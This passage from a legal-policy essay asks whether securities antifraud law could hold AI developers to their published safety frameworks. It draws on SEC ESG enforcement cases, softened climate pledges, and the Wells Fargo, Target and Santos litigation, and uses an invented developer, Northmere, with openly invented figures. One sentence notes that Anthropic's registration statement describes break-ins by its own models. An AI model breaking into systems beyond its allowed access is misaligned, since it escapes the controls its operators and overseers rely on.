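Vale is the only one of the seven that the SEC accused of violating Rule 10b-5, and the agency gave up that claim in the settlement. Bloomberg Law's *Vale to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle SEC Suit* (2023) reports that the SEC agreed not to oppose Vale's motion to dismiss the allegations of intentional fraud. The remaining claims were presumably those under section 17(a)(2) and (3), which require only negligence, and those under the reporting rules. Vale paid a $25 million penalty and gave up another $30.9 million in gains and interest, according to the SEC's *Brazilian Mining Company to Pay $55.9 Million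 to Settle Charges* (2023). The total was about 1.4% of the market value that its shareholders had lost.

### Keurig's recycling tests

The SEC brought a case against Keurig without finding that anyone had lied. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Keurig Dr Pepper Inc* (2024), a company that is now part of Keurig announced in 2014 that all its single-serve coffee pods would be recyclable by 2020. People in the recycling industry doubted that their plants could handle anything so small, so from 2016 the company sent pods with tracking chips through recycling plants in the United States and Canada. The pods typically got far enough through the process that the plants could potentially have sorted them for sale.

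Two of the recycling companies involved, which operated more than a third of the recycling facilities in the United States, told Keurig that they did not presently intend to accept pods. One explained that small or hard-to-recycle items did not bring enough benefit "to make the financial case" for collecting them from households.

In its annual reports filed in February 2020 and February 2021, Keurig told investors that it had tested extensively with recycling facilities to validate that the pods "can be effectively recycled". It did not mention the objections. The SEC fined Keurig under section 13(a), which requires listed companies to file complete and accurate annual reports, and made no finding about intent. In the press release, an official said that a company that discusses an issue in its annual report must give investors what they need "to get the full picture" (SEC, 2024).

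SEC commissioner Hester Peirce dissented in *Not so Fast* (Peirce 2024), arguing that Keurig had claimed only that its pods could be recycled, and that this was not false just because recyclers refused them for commercial reasons. Peirce also objected that the SEC had never found the claim material. The agency's closest evidence of materiality was consumer research from 2016, in which some people said they thought about the environment when choosing a coffee machine. The SEC rarely brings a case under section 13(a) alone, and Peirce took the lack of a Rule 10b-5 charge as a sign that this case was weak.

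The objection about materiality seems the stronger of the two. Someone who reads that a company tested its product *with* recycling facilities would naturally assume that those facilities were willing to take it. But coffee drinkers' concerns are only indirect evidence of shareholders' concerns. The same problem weakens any argument based on Anthropic's warning that it might lose customers by seeming less safe.

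A listed AI developer could get into the same trouble if it wrote in its annual report that tests with outside experts had validated its safeguards, when two of those experts had told it that the safeguards would not hold up in ordinary use. The developer could also give Peirce's answer, that the safeguards did work in the tests and it claimed nothing more.

### Fund managers and their own policies

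The other five companies manage investments for clients. Each had described a procedure or standard to its clients and then failed to apply it consistently.

The case against DWS, an asset manager majority-owned by Deutsche Bank, is the closest parallel to an AI developer neglecting its safety framework. DWS put its ESG policy on its US website in January 2019. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of DWS Investment Management Americas, Inc* (2023), some senior portfolio managers did not know about the policy or were unsure whether it applied to them, and the team responsible for ESG integration at first consisted of one employee in Frankfurt. DWS left the policy on its website even after staff checked a sample of that year's research notes in late 2020 and found that only about 54% of the notes on shares and 21% of those on bonds and similar investments mentioned ESG criteria.

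DWS had also paid for a magazine article in which an executive said that every investment team used its ESG software to make decisions. Its reviewers had changed "every" to "most", but the article came out with the original word and nobody at the company noticed.

In its DWS's *Statement following U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission Settlements*, the company stressed that the SEC had found no intent to defraud and no misstatement in its funds' prospectuses. It also said the agency had not found that staff were ignoring ESG factors, only that DWS lacked the procedures to document their work. That is a fair description of much of the case, but it will not comfort a developer, since DWS paid $19 million largely because it couldn't show that it was doing what it had said. (It paid another $6 million over money-laundering controls, which had nothing to do with ESG.)

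The SEC's *In the Matter of BNY Mellon Investment Adviser, Inc* (2022) describes one fund that made 185 investments in a little over two years, 67 of them without the review that its prospectus implied. The compliance staff who checked the company's prospectuses for accuracy did not learn until March 2020 that some investments were being made without the review.

Goldman completed its ESG questionnaires late. Almost three months after one fund launched, analysts had completed them for only 34 of its 79 holdings, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Goldman Sachs Asset Management, L.P.* (2022). Some staff thought the questionnaire was optional. The SEC charged Goldman only with failing to adopt and follow proper compliance procedures, and did not accuse it of misleading investors.

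The SEC (2024) found that Invesco had no written policy defining "ESG integration" while it was telling clients what percentage of its parent company's assets were ESG integrated.

### Present practice and future goals

Most of the challenged statements were clearly about something current or recent, such as the condition of a dam, the result of a test or the share of investments that analysts had reviewed. Someone inside the company could have checked each one on the day it was published.

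WisdomTree is the difficult case because its statement was partly a promise about what its funds would buy next. The prospectuses for its three funds said that they excluded companies involved in fossil fuels or tobacco "regardless of revenue measures". But this was also a standing rule, and the SEC treated the statement as false because the funds were already breaking it. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of WisdomTree Asset Management, Inc* (2024), the company had bought data covering only some kinds of fossil fuel business, and by September 2020 it knew that companies in other kinds were passing its screen. One fund owned shares in a railway that hauled coal.

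In November 2022, after an SEC examination, WisdomTree softened the pledge. It dropped the absolute wording and rewrote the prospectuses so that "fossil fuels-related activities" meant only Arctic oil and gas, oil sands and thermal coal. The SEC treated the violation as ending with that change. It did not object to the weaker promise or criticise WisdomTree for not telling investors why the promise had changed. For an AI developer, this suggests that the risky period is when the old policy is still published but staff have stopped following it.

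Companies in two other cases had also set ambitious goals, and the SEC challenged neither goal. Keurig said in its annual report that it had met its 2020 target, and the agency challenged only the claim about testing. Invesco aimed to have 100% of its assets ESG integrated. According to the law firm Kramer Levin, it kept that goal unchanged despite concerns inside the company, but the charges concerned the percentage it said it had already reached. The law firm Vinson & Elkins had noticed the pattern earlier, in the BNY Mellon case, remarking in *SEC Charges Investment Advisor with ESG Disclosure Violations* that the agency was not charging a company that had promised to go carbon neutral.

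Seven cases are too few to prove that the SEC regarded goals as off limits. The SEC may have started with statements that were easy to disprove. A company that announced a target it never meant to meet could still face the usual claim that it made an insincere promise.

The table below gives the nearest equivalent of each statement in a safety framework.

| SEC case | Equivalent claim by an AI developer | What would make it misleading |
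|---|---|---|
| BNY Mellon | "We test every model for dangerous capabilities" | Some models skipped the tests |
| Goldman Sachs | "A risk assessment informs each release decision" | Staff write the assessment after the release |
| DWS | "Our teams must follow this framework" | Internal checks find that many don't, and the text stays up |
| Vale | "Outside evaluators have approved our safeguards" | The developer withheld bad results from them |
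| Keurig | "Our testing validated the safeguards" | It leaves out serious objections from the testers |
| WisdomTree | "We never release a model above this threshold without these safeguards" | It has already released one |
| Invesco | "90% of our research falls under the framework" | Nobody has defined what counts |
| None | "We will pause training if safeguards fall behind" | The company did not mean it at the time |

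The ESG cases offer the least support for an antifraud claim based on the pause promise in the last row. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite brought its statements closer to the kind the SEC punished, because the new Risk Reports make many claims about the present. The goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap are like Keurig's 2020 target, which the SEC did not punish.

### Cases that did not need intent

None of the seven cases ended with a finding that anyone had intended to deceive investors, so they support an argument about Rule 10b-5 less than they first appear to. In the fund managers' cases the SEC relied mainly on the Investment Advisers Act, under which it could prove most of its charges by showing simple negligence. The Act applies to people who are paid to give investment advice, so the SEC could not use it against an AI developer over its safety framework.

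The agency can also punish a careless developer under section 17(a)(2) when the developer sells securities, as it apparently did with Vale, and under section 13(a) once the developer is listed. Anthropic faced only section 17(a)(2) before its offering, but now both sections apply to it.

Companies also have a practical reason to insist on settling without an admission or finding of intent. An SEC order for intentional fraud normally bars a company for five years from using Rule 506, the exemption behind most private placements, unless the agency grants a waiver. A private developer that raises billions of dollars every year could hardly accept that, and would probably pay much more to settle for negligence. The public record would then show only carelessness, even if board papers showed intent.

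### The SEC's retreat

Many of these cases came out of the Climate and ESG Task Force, which the SEC's enforcement division set up in March 2021. According to Sustainable Investor, the task force closed in September 2024. The WisdomTree and Invesco settlements followed in the next two months, and the law firm Crowell concluded in *SEC ESG Enforcement Is Still Alive* that the agency would keep bringing such cases without a task force. But the SEC does not appear to have brought a comparable case since the Invesco settlement, which it announced on 8 November 2024, three days after Donald Trump won the presidential election.

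The SEC also abandoned its climate disclosure rule. The rule, adopted in March 2024, would have required listed companies to report material climate risks and, if they had a material climate target, to describe their progress every year. A company that had quietly given up on its target would therefore have had to address the subject. Opponents sued, and the SEC suspended the rule in April 2024 while the courts considered it. In March 2025 the commissioners voted to stop defending it. The Eighth Circuit put the case on hold that September until the agency either reconsidered the rule or defended it again, and no company has ever had to comply with it.

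So in 2026 the SEC has a rule on climate targets that it will not defend, and antifraud powers it has stopped using for ESG claims. Paul Atkins, who became chairman in April 2025, has argued that companies should have to disclose only what matters financially to investors. A developer's safety framework might or might not meet that standard. It looks like an ESG policy if it is about protecting the public, but a false claim that a company has tested its models also resembles the false claims about AI products that the SEC still pursues, as it did against the founder of Nate in 2025.

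The SEC's retreat may end before companies' liability does. The SEC generally has five years to seek a penalty, so it could sue until November 2031 over a false statement in Anthropic's registration statement. A new president will take office in January 2029 and can choose a new chairman, so a company that drafts its safety claims for the current commission risks a penalty from a stricter one.

### What is left to private investors and states

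Private investors generally cannot claim damages under the provisions that let the SEC punish carelessness. Courts do not allow such claims under sections 206 or 13(a), and most appeals courts have rejected them under section 17(a). Investors are mostly left with Rule 10b-5, which requires them to prove a loss as well as intent or recklessness. Vale's shareholders could point to a collapse in the share price as evidence of loss, but a Keurig shareholder would have struggled to show that the company's failure to disclose two recyclers' objections to its pods had caused one.

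Section 11 is the main federal exception, but it would not have covered DWS's policy, which was on its website and not in a registration statement.

States can do more. New York has the Martin Act, though it lost the case it brought against Exxon under that law. California's SB 53 directly addresses the problem in the DWS case by prohibiting large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they implement their safety frameworks. It applies even if no one has bought shares. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, and developers have a defense if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

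Some states don't want companies to keep such commitments. In December 2023, Tennessee sued the asset manager BlackRock under the state's consumer protection law, alleging that it had misled people about how strongly ESG aims influenced its investments. Tennessee objected that BlackRock was doing too much to pursue those aims. An official who thinks AI developers are too cautious could similarly sue one for hiding how much its safety policy limits its products.

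## What followed when companies softened their pledges

WisdomTree weakened its fossil fuel pledge in 2022, and the SEC did not object to the new wording. Between 2023 and 2025, three much larger companies, BP, Shell and Unilever, publicly lowered commitments that had made headlines. None appears to have faced a US securities suit for doing so. Investors have sued other companies over social and climate pledges, but they challenged the original promise or the company's conduct while the promise was in force.

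### BP, Shell and Unilever

| Announcement | Old pledge | New pledge | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP, February 2023 | Produce 40% less oil and gas in 2030 than in 2019 | 25% less | The world needed secure and affordable energy as well as cleaner energy |
| BP, February 2025 | 25% less, or about 2 million barrels a day | 2.3 to 2.5 million barrels a day in 2030 | BP had moved too fast into low-carbon energy |
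| Shell, March 2024 | Cut the carbon intensity of the energy it sells by 20% by 2030 and 45% by 2035 | 15% to 20% by 2030, with no target for 2035 | Nobody knew how fast the energy transition would go |
| Unilever, April 2024 | Halve its use of new plastic by 2025 | Cut it by about 30% by 2026 | The company wanted fewer and more realistic goals |

BP's shares rose by about 8% on the day it first softened its climate pledge, but it also announced a record annual profit of $27.7 billion, a higher dividend and a share buyback. *Behind Schedule*, a paper on companies' climate commitments, uses the episode to argue that softening a pledge provokes little backlash, though it attributes the rise in the share price mostly to the profits.

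In 2025 BP's shares slipped on the day it announced its new plan, but it also slowed its buybacks that day. The shares had already jumped by about 7% earlier that month on news that Elliott, an activist fund, had bought a stake and might press for changes. Other news also complicates the other two cases. Shell lowered its targets on a day when the International Energy Agency raised its forecast for oil demand and crude reached its highest price in about four months. Unilever's shares rose sharply within a week of its announcement, but that was after it reported good sales.

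All three companies' shares trade in New York as depositary receipts, so Rule 10b-5 applies to people who buy or sell them there. A claim would still have been hard to make. BP's existing shareholders gained from the 2023 announcement. Someone who had sold the week before would have had to show that BP had misled them and how much of the 8% rise came from the weaker target rather than the profits.

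The nearest thing to a securities complaint came in February 2023, when the campaign group Global Witness asked the SEC to investigate whether Shell was misleading investors by counting spending on gas as spending on renewables. The complaint was about how Shell described its existing business, and it came a year before Shell lowered its targets. The SEC has not announced any action.

All three companies explained themselves anyway. In 2025, BP told investors that its new strategy was meant to increase cash flow and returns. Shareholders are the people most likely to welcome a commercial reason like this. An AI developer that dropped a promise to pause in order to protect a launch date might be embarrassed to tell its customers or the public, but it would have much less reason to hide this from investors.

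Shareholders also responded through votes at company meetings. About 78% backed Shell's revised climate strategy in an advisory vote in May 2024. BP did not offer a vote on its 2025 strategy, and about 24% of the votes at its annual meeting went against re-electing the chairman, Helge Lund, who had already said he would leave. Some of those investors were protesting that BP had not consulted them. Their protest was closer to a demand for an explanation than anything in the securities cases.

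### Targets that disappeared

Companies that announce a retreat are probably a poor guide to the rest, because many simply stop mentioning a pledge. The best evidence comes from a study that Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu published in *Nature Climate Change* in 2025. They examined 1,041 companies that had set emissions targets for 2020 and reported them to CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental disclosures. Lu, Kim and Jiang, in *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, a summary of the working paper, give these results:

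| Outcome of the 2020 target | Companies | Share of the sample | News coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 61% | 14 articles |
| Missed | 88 | 8% | Three companies |
| Disappeared | 320 | 31% | None found |

A target "disappeared" if the company had set it in an earlier year and the researchers could not find out what became of it. Some of these companies had moved the goal to a later date. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair, which announced in 2017 that it would cut its emissions intensity by about 17% by 2020. When 2020 came, the airline's financial statements did not mention that target, but it had set two new ones, for 2025 and 2045. (The reporter chose this example. The researchers' agreement with CDP prevents them from naming companies.)

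The companies that kept quiet seem to have done worse than the ones that reported. The researchers checked 117 of the 320, all of which had aimed to reduce their total emissions, and found that 63% would have missed their targets, compared with 12% of the companies that disclosed a result. If the 63% held for all 320, about 200 more companies would have missed, and the overall failure rate would be about 28% instead of 8%. The 117 may not be typical of the rest, but the gap is large enough that an investor should treat silence about an expired target as bad news.

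Companies that admitted failure to CDP often did not acknowledge it elsewhere. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies. Only 26 of these companies acknowledged in their reports that they had not fully met their targets, and only 16 used plain words such as "missing" or "fail to achieve". No company issued a press release about missing its target, while the researchers found 12 articles based on press releases from companies that had met theirs.

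They then tested whether the 88 companies had suffered for missing their targets. They found no significant penalty in share prices, trading volumes, the tone of media coverage, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals. Trellis, a news site that covers sustainable business, quotes their conclusion that "firms do not face penalties for failing their emissions reduction targets". Setting a new target, by contrast, attracted wide coverage and pleased the rating agencies.

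Investors may have known about the failures and not cared, or they may never have heard of them. The researchers lean towards thinking they hadn't heard. The sample was large enough to detect a fairly small effect if everyone had learned of the failures on known dates. Suppose each company's shares typically move by 2% a day for reasons specific to that company. The average for 88 unrelated companies would then have a standard error of 2% ÷ √88, or about 0.2%, so an average fall of a little over 0.4% would be statistically significant. (For Northmere alone, the fall had to exceed 3.9%.) But if a company announces a failure only in a line of a sustainability report that few people read, there may be no single day when investors learn of it. Companies made no announcement at all about the 320 targets that disappeared.

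Each reading creates a different problem for a plaintiff. If investors didn't care about the failure, it was not material. If they never heard about it, it might have been material, but the company had mostly just stayed silent, and after *Macquarie* silence alone is not enough for a claim under Rule 10b-5(b). A company that boasts of its record on climate goals while leaving out the ones it missed would be easier to sue.

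A later paper, *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025), suggests that many investors never wanted the targets. It used generative AI to find 2,417 announcements of new targets. Share prices tended to fall when companies made them, and fell further when the disclosures were more credible. The companies whose share prices fell most went on to cut their emissions more. Investors apparently believed the more credible promises and expected them to be expensive. The paper gives two reasons why companies make such promises anyway. Some of the benefits arrive later, when climate regulation does, and some executives' pay depends on ESG goals.

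If a credible pledge lowers the share price, dropping it should raise the price, as in the Northmere example. That is only an inference, because the paper measured what happened when companies announced targets, not when they withdrew them. Good evidence on open withdrawals is scarce, partly because there have been few. Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) found that rollbacks of net-zero targets "remain the exception". However, most of those targets have deadlines that are still decades away, whereas the companies in the 2020 study had reached their deadlines.

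### Wells Fargo's interviews

In March 2020 the bank Wells Fargo announced a rule for filling most of its US jobs paying more than $100,000. At least half of the people it interviewed had to be "diverse", a category that covered race, sex, sexual orientation, disability and military service. A year later it reported that 91% of the relevant vacancies had met the rule. Investors who sued under Rule 10b-5 alleged that managers were meeting it by interviewing diverse candidates for jobs they had already promised to someone else.

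Judge Trina Thompson dismissed the first version of the suit in August 2023. The investors filed a new version with more accounts from former employees. One recruiter said that 70% to 80% of open positions in commercial banking involved such interviews, and a vice president in North Carolina believed she had sat through at least six. Judge Thompson let the case continue in *SEB Investment Management AB v. Wells Fargo & Company* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024).

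Wells Fargo argued that it had promised only to interview diverse candidates, not to hire them. The judge rejected this because the bank had presented the rule as a way "to improve workforce diversity", and a reasonable investor would expect it to run interviews that could achieve that, not to interview people who had no chance of getting the job. The investors also had good evidence of scienter for such an early stage of the case. One employee had complained to the board in February 2021, and another had emailed nearly 250 colleagues and executives that September. The bank also kept records of every interview, and its directors received regular updates on diversity.

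The investors alleged wrongdoing in the practice behind Wells Fargo's claim. The bank did suspend the rule on 6 June 2022, after federal prosecutors sent it a subpoena. Three days earlier, *Business Insider* had quoted an executive as saying that the rule "is working". The investors challenged that quotation too, but because of the sham interviews, not because the bank was about to suspend the rule. In the order, the judge treated the suspension as background.

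Law360's *SEB Investment Management AB et al v. Wells Fargo & Company* reports that in April 2025 the judge certified a class of thousands of investors, who said that the share price had fallen when the truth came out. The bank agreed to pay $85 million that October, just before arguments were due on whether the case should go to trial. The judge approved the settlement on 21 May 2026, according to *Court Approves $85 Million Settlement in Wells Fargo Diversity Hiring Suit* (2026), an announcement by the investors' lawyers, Kessler Topaz. In a related suit against the bank's executives, HR Dive reports, Wells Fargo agreed to put $100 million into mortgage assistance for people who have low or moderate incomes or are buying homes in poorer areas. No court decided whether the interviews were a sham.

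The case is a concern for AI developers because the bank's statements may have been literally true. Suppose a developer tells investors that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities to decide whether a release is safe. It runs the tests, but managers have fixed the launch date and would not move it whatever the results were. Under Judge Thompson's reasoning, an investor could argue that the tests were equivalent to interviewing someone for a job that had already been filled. The investor would need the kind of evidence the Wells Fargo investors had, from staff who had seen the practice and told the people in charge about it.

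### Target and the risk of keeping a pledge

The retailer Target faced nearly the opposite complaint, that it had pursued its social commitments without telling investors how much this might cost them. In May 2023 it displayed merchandise for Pride Month, including children's clothes, at the front of its stores. Some customers boycotted the company, and it lost about $10 billion in market value between 18 and 23 May.

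A group of shareholders sued Target, and in *Craig v. Target Corporation* (2024) a judge in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss the case. Target had warned in its 2022 annual report that it might lose customers' goodwill if it failed to meet its diversity goals. The judge noted that Target had not warned that *pursuing* those goals could have the same effect, though the shareholders alleged that it knew this from a boycott in 2016. Target replied that the whole world knew it supported gay and transgender people. The judge thought investors might still not have known that it planned a more prominent campaign.

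The shareholders also challenged Target's statements about oversight. The company had told them that a board committee was responsible for monitoring "social and political issues and risks". Those statements could be misleading if the committee did not monitor these risks, or watched for criticism from only one side, because naming a formal committee suggests that someone is doing careful work. Many AI developers describe boards or committees that oversee severe risks. If such a committee rarely met or never saw the test results, investors could have a claim even if the developer kept every promise in its safety framework.

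Target scaled back its diversity programmes in January 2025, and more suits followed within weeks. One came from the State Board of Administration of Florida (2025), which manages the state's pension money. Fortune (2025) reports that Florida's attorney general accused Target of failing to disclose "the known risks" of its diversity and Pride initiatives. These suits did not challenge the cutbacks either. According to Target's *Item 3. Legal Proceedings*, one proposed class covers people who bought shares up to August 2023 and the other covers people who bought up to November 2024, so both periods ended before the cutbacks.

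A court in Florida combined the two class actions against Target in July 2025 and sent them to Minnesota that November. *2 Firms To Lead Target Investor Suit Over Pride Month Merch* (Price, 2026) reports that two law firms took the lead in June 2026, when the cases were still at an early stage. Target says it will defend itself vigorously.

Target believed that its retreat from diversity programmes had hurt sales. Some customers who had supported the programmes began a boycott of their own. In May 2025 the company reported that quarterly sales at comparable stores and online had fallen by 3.8%. Its chief executive attributed the fall partly to the reaction to the January changes, and also to weak consumer confidence and uncertainty about tariffs. It is not known how much each cause contributed.

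### Santos and the grounds for a long-range plan

The Australian case *ACCR v. Santos* tested whether a climate promise was sound when the company made it. Santos, an oil and gas producer, had told investors that it had a clear and credible plan to cut emissions from its own operations and energy use by 26% to 30% by 2030 and to reach net zero by 2040. The Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility (ACCR), a shareholder group, said the plan rested on undisclosed assumptions. According to Allens' *ACCR v Santos* (2026), ACCR alleged that the plan excluded emissions from making hydrogen out of natural gas and from future oil and gas exploration, and that it relied on speculative offsets such as more carbon capture and storage. ACCR also objected to Santos calling this hydrogen "clean" and "zero emissions".

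The group sued under laws against misleading conduct, including one about financial products, in this case Santos's shares (MinterEllison's *Greenwashing under scrutiny* sets out the provisions). These laws are easier to use than Rule 10b-5 because the person suing does not have to prove an intent to deceive. They also require a company to have reasonable grounds for any promise or prediction it makes.

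On 17 February 2026, Justice Markovic of the Federal Court of Australia still dismissed all of ACCR's claims and ordered the group to pay Santos's costs. According to Clifford Chance's *Australian court dismisses Santos greenwashing case* (2026), a company may publish an ambitious target or roadmap if it has a reasonable basis and makes clear that the plan depends on future technology, markets and regulation. The judge also considered what was normal in the industry. She accepted that readers would understand that such long-range targets involved assumptions "beyond Santos' control", as quoted in AICD's *Santos successfully defends ACCR greenwashing allegations*.

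The court reached that view after closely examining how Santos had prepared its figures. Drilled, a news outlet critical of the ruling, reports that ACCR had direct evidence of the chief executive telling staff to alter emissions data, outside the company's normal process, in a way that made its future emissions look lower. The judgment runs to 337 pages and quotes internal documents at length, so investors learned a great deal about how Santos had arrived at its promise, even though Santos won. A US suit that a judge dismisses at the start would reveal much less.

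ACCR called the case the first in the world to test a company's net-zero claims, and said it had improved climate reporting in Australia and abroad. Mallesons' *A lesson on climate disclosures* noted soon after the ruling that the group could appeal but had not said it would.

Santos had not withdrawn its targets, so the case against it challenged the original claim. An AI developer accused of publishing an unrealistic promise to pause could use much of Santos's defense, starting with the uncertainty of the technology. The argument about long time horizons would help the developer less, because its models may reach the threshold for a pause within a couple of years.

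### From climate targets to safety promises

Many companies that missed climate targets seem to have escaped consequences because few people noticed. People would notice if a leading AI developer dropped its best-known promise, because few companies have safety frameworks and many people read them closely, as the reaction to Anthropic's February rewrite showed. A smaller change, such as dropping one of several tests, could still go unnoticed.

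BP, Shell and Unilever were also closely watched, and they gave reasons without any obvious threat of a securities suit. The same antifraud law applied to the 320 companies whose targets disappeared, at least those with shares traded in the United States, but it did not get them to report on those targets. This suggests that publicity does more than Rule 10b-5 to make companies explain a softened pledge. The evidence is weak because large companies differ from small ones in many ways and outsiders cannot see what the companies' lawyers told them.

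The climate record is least useful for predicting what would happen after an accident. A company that misses its emissions target adds a little to a worldwide problem, and no particular flood or drought can be blamed on it. An AI developer that skipped a safeguard might cause a disaster that investigators could trace to its model, and its shareholders would lose money at once. The suits against Wells Fargo and Target both followed events that investors could link to a fall in the share price. The litigation against BP over Deepwater Horizon and against Massey over its mine is a closer guide, because investors in those cases could compare a disaster with the company's earlier claims about safety.

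Safety is also part of what some AI developers sell. Drivers rarely choose a petrol station because of BP's production targets, so BP could change them without losing many customers. Target's experience in 2025 is a better comparison, because some of its customers did care about the commitments it cut. Anthropic has warned investors of a similar danger, but there is no sign that it lost business because of the February rewrite. Its revenue kept growing quickly, although its models had improved in the meantime, and sales might have grown even faster if it had kept the promise.

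Softening an AI safety pledge probably moves a company's share price in the same direction as softening a climate pledge did. A promise to pause AI development resembles BP's promise to produce less oil, since both commit a company to forgo profitable business to benefit people who mostly own no shares in it. If dropping such a promise raises the share price, only people who sold before the rise have a financial complaint, and no such seller appears to have sued over a softened climate pledge.

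## Whether liability produces explanations or more cautious wording

Publicity already puts pressure on companies to explain a softened pledge. If Rule 10b-5 adds to that pressure, it does so mostly through the general counsel, the chief lawyer who reads an announcement before it goes out. Suppose the board of Northmere, the invented developer, has just voted to drop its promise to pause training, and the chief executive asks the general counsel what to tell people.

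She could recommend a full explanation, one accurate sentence, or silence. She could also advise the company to hedge future promises or stop making them. In the earlier example, buyers overpaid by a total of $0.9 billion when Northmere concealed the change. She uses that amount as the cost of losing a suit and guesses how likely the company would be to lose.

| What Northmere does | Chance of losing a suit | Expected cost |
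|---|---|---|
| Deletes the promise and says nothing | 2% | $18 million |
| Announces the change in one accurate sentence | 0.1% | $0.9 million |
| Announces the change and explains it at length | 0.3% | $2.7 million |
| Never makes the promise | Close to zero | Close to zero |

The percentages are invented, but their order follows from the law. Replacing silence with one sentence saves $17.1 million. Adding reasons then costs $1.8 million, because each reason is another statement that the board papers might contradict. The threat of a suit therefore gives Northmere a strong incentive to admit the change and a weak incentive not to explain it. The extra $1.8 million is trivial for a company this size, and a good explanation would pay for itself if it kept one large customer, but then Northmere would be explaining the change because of the customer rather than the antifraud rule.

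Lawyers' actual advice is probably more cautious than this arithmetic implies, because people blame a general counsel for a lawsuit but rarely for goodwill lost through a terse announcement.

### Saying less

*Disasters and Disclosures* (Langevoort, 2019), a study of securities suits that follow corporate catastrophes, helps explain why lawyers like silence. The law contains no clear duty to disclose known risks. Under Rule 10b-5, a company generally has to reveal a risk only once it has said enough to put that kind of risk "in play", and courts have trouble deciding when that has happened. A lawyer who can't predict which statements will trigger this duty can easily respond by having the company say less.

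Companies with climate goals often behave this way. Nearly a third of the 2020 emissions targets in the study by Jiang, Kim and Lu disappeared. In 2022 the climate consultancy South Pole surveyed more than 1,200 companies and found that nearly a quarter did not plan to publicise their science-based emissions targets, a practice known as greenhushing. Neither finding shows that companies were afraid of lawsuits. They might have wanted to avoid campaigners, politicians who dislike such targets, or the embarrassment of failing.

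Listed companies also seem to volunteer good news about AI more readily than bad. Ilan Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related filings that 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025 on Form 8-K, which companies use to report important events between regular reports. A language model classed 4,952 of the filings as positive in tone, 1,367 as negative and 1,121 as neutral, and the rest had too little readable text. Safety and guardrails rarely came up. Microsoft made only ten of the filings and Amazon 14. Most of the companies use AI rather than develop it, so they may have had little to report about safety.

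### Adding qualifications

*New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026), by three partners at the law firm Cooley, advises companies to search their public statements for words like "all", "every" and "fully", which can turn a general message into a claim that a court can test.

A developer that took this advice might replace "we test every model for dangerous capabilities" with "we take a rigorous approach to evaluating our models", which is too vague to sue over or to learn anything from. But Pao and colleagues also tell companies to document the factual basis for each claim before making it. Someone who has to document the basis for "every" may discover that the company skipped two models, and can then correct the sentence or, better, have the models tested.

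Evidence on risk warnings is also mixed. Strauss and colleagues cite an analysis which found that 56% of Fortune 500 companies listed AI as a risk in their latest annual reports in 2024. But an academic study they also cite found that companies such as Netflix and Salesforce discussed it only in boilerplate, and SEC staff repeatedly wrote to companies asking for more detail. Older research is more favorable to liability. Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard studied warnings from before 2005, when the SEC did not yet require them in annual reports. They found that companies at greater risk of securities suits disclosed more risks, revised the wording more from year to year and wrote more readably.

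Anthropic's registration statement is closer to the second picture, since it describes particular break-ins by the company's models. By Chakravorti's count, its risk factors run to 69,800 words, about 30% of the document. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take nearly five hours. An investor who wants to know what Anthropic will do if its safeguards fall behind has to find the answer in all that text. Risk factors are also a poor place to look for an explanation of a policy change, because the SEC requires companies to describe what could go wrong, not why they changed a policy.

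Plaintiffs can also use a company's candid public statements about risk against it in court. Anthropic had warned investors that this might happen, and it soon did. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, brought for four nonprofits, asks a California court to restrain Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. It cites Anthropic's admission, in an amendment to its registration statement filed the same week, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The complaint gives general counsels a reason to warn people less. Section 11 limits how far a company can cut its warnings during a public offering, but a private developer has more freedom to stay quiet.

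### Making no promise

A developer can avoid most of these problems by promising nothing specific. Anthropic moved in that direction in February 2026, when it described the items in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as public goals rather than hard commitments. Nothing public shows that securities liability played a part in this change, and neither the company nor Karnofsky gave it as a reason, although Anthropic filed to go public eight months later.

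Antifraud law penalises specific claims most heavily, and those are the claims outsiders can best use to hold a developer to account. A developer that has promised to pause at a defined threshold faces more legal risk than one that has only said it takes safety seriously. Over time, this could lead developers to make fewer specific promises, leaving the public with fewer to ask about. This effect is limited because developers also make promises to win customers, recruit researchers and persuade governments to trust them.

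### Is everything securities fraud?

Using Rule 10b-5 to police AI safety would extend the familiar and much criticised practice of treating corporate misconduct as securities fraud. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine has said that for US public companies "every crime is also securities fraud". A company does something bad, the news comes out, its shares fall, and shareholders sue because it hadn't told them. Levine finds this strange, since companies usually do the bad thing to make money for those same shareholders.

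In *Is Everything Securities Fraud?* (2022), the law professor Emily Strauss examined nearly 500 class actions from 2010 to 2015. She classed 16.5% of them, roughly 80 suits, as event-driven, meaning that the main victims of the alleged misconduct were people other than investors. According to *Will Mandatory ESG Disclosure Reduce Event-Driven Securities Litigation?* (2021), a blog post on her findings, judges dismissed 55% of the ordinary suits, and the dismissal rate for event-driven suits was almost 20 percentage points lower. The event-driven suits also produced larger settlements, although critics tend to call such suits frivolous.

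That does not prove the claims were better. Institutional investors often brought them after a regulator had begun investigating a large company, so the plaintiffs may have started with evidence that most investors lack. Strauss thinks their merit is not clear-cut. If AI cases follow the same pattern, shareholders will tend to sue after a regulator has started asking why a developer changed its policy, and their suits will add more to the cost than to what the public knows.

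Under the law as Langevoort describes it, two developers could skip the same test and have the same accident, yet one might owe its shareholders billions and the other nothing, because the first had boasted about the test and the second had never mentioned it. This is a haphazard way to regulate safety, although it is less odd if the rule is meant only to stop companies from lying.

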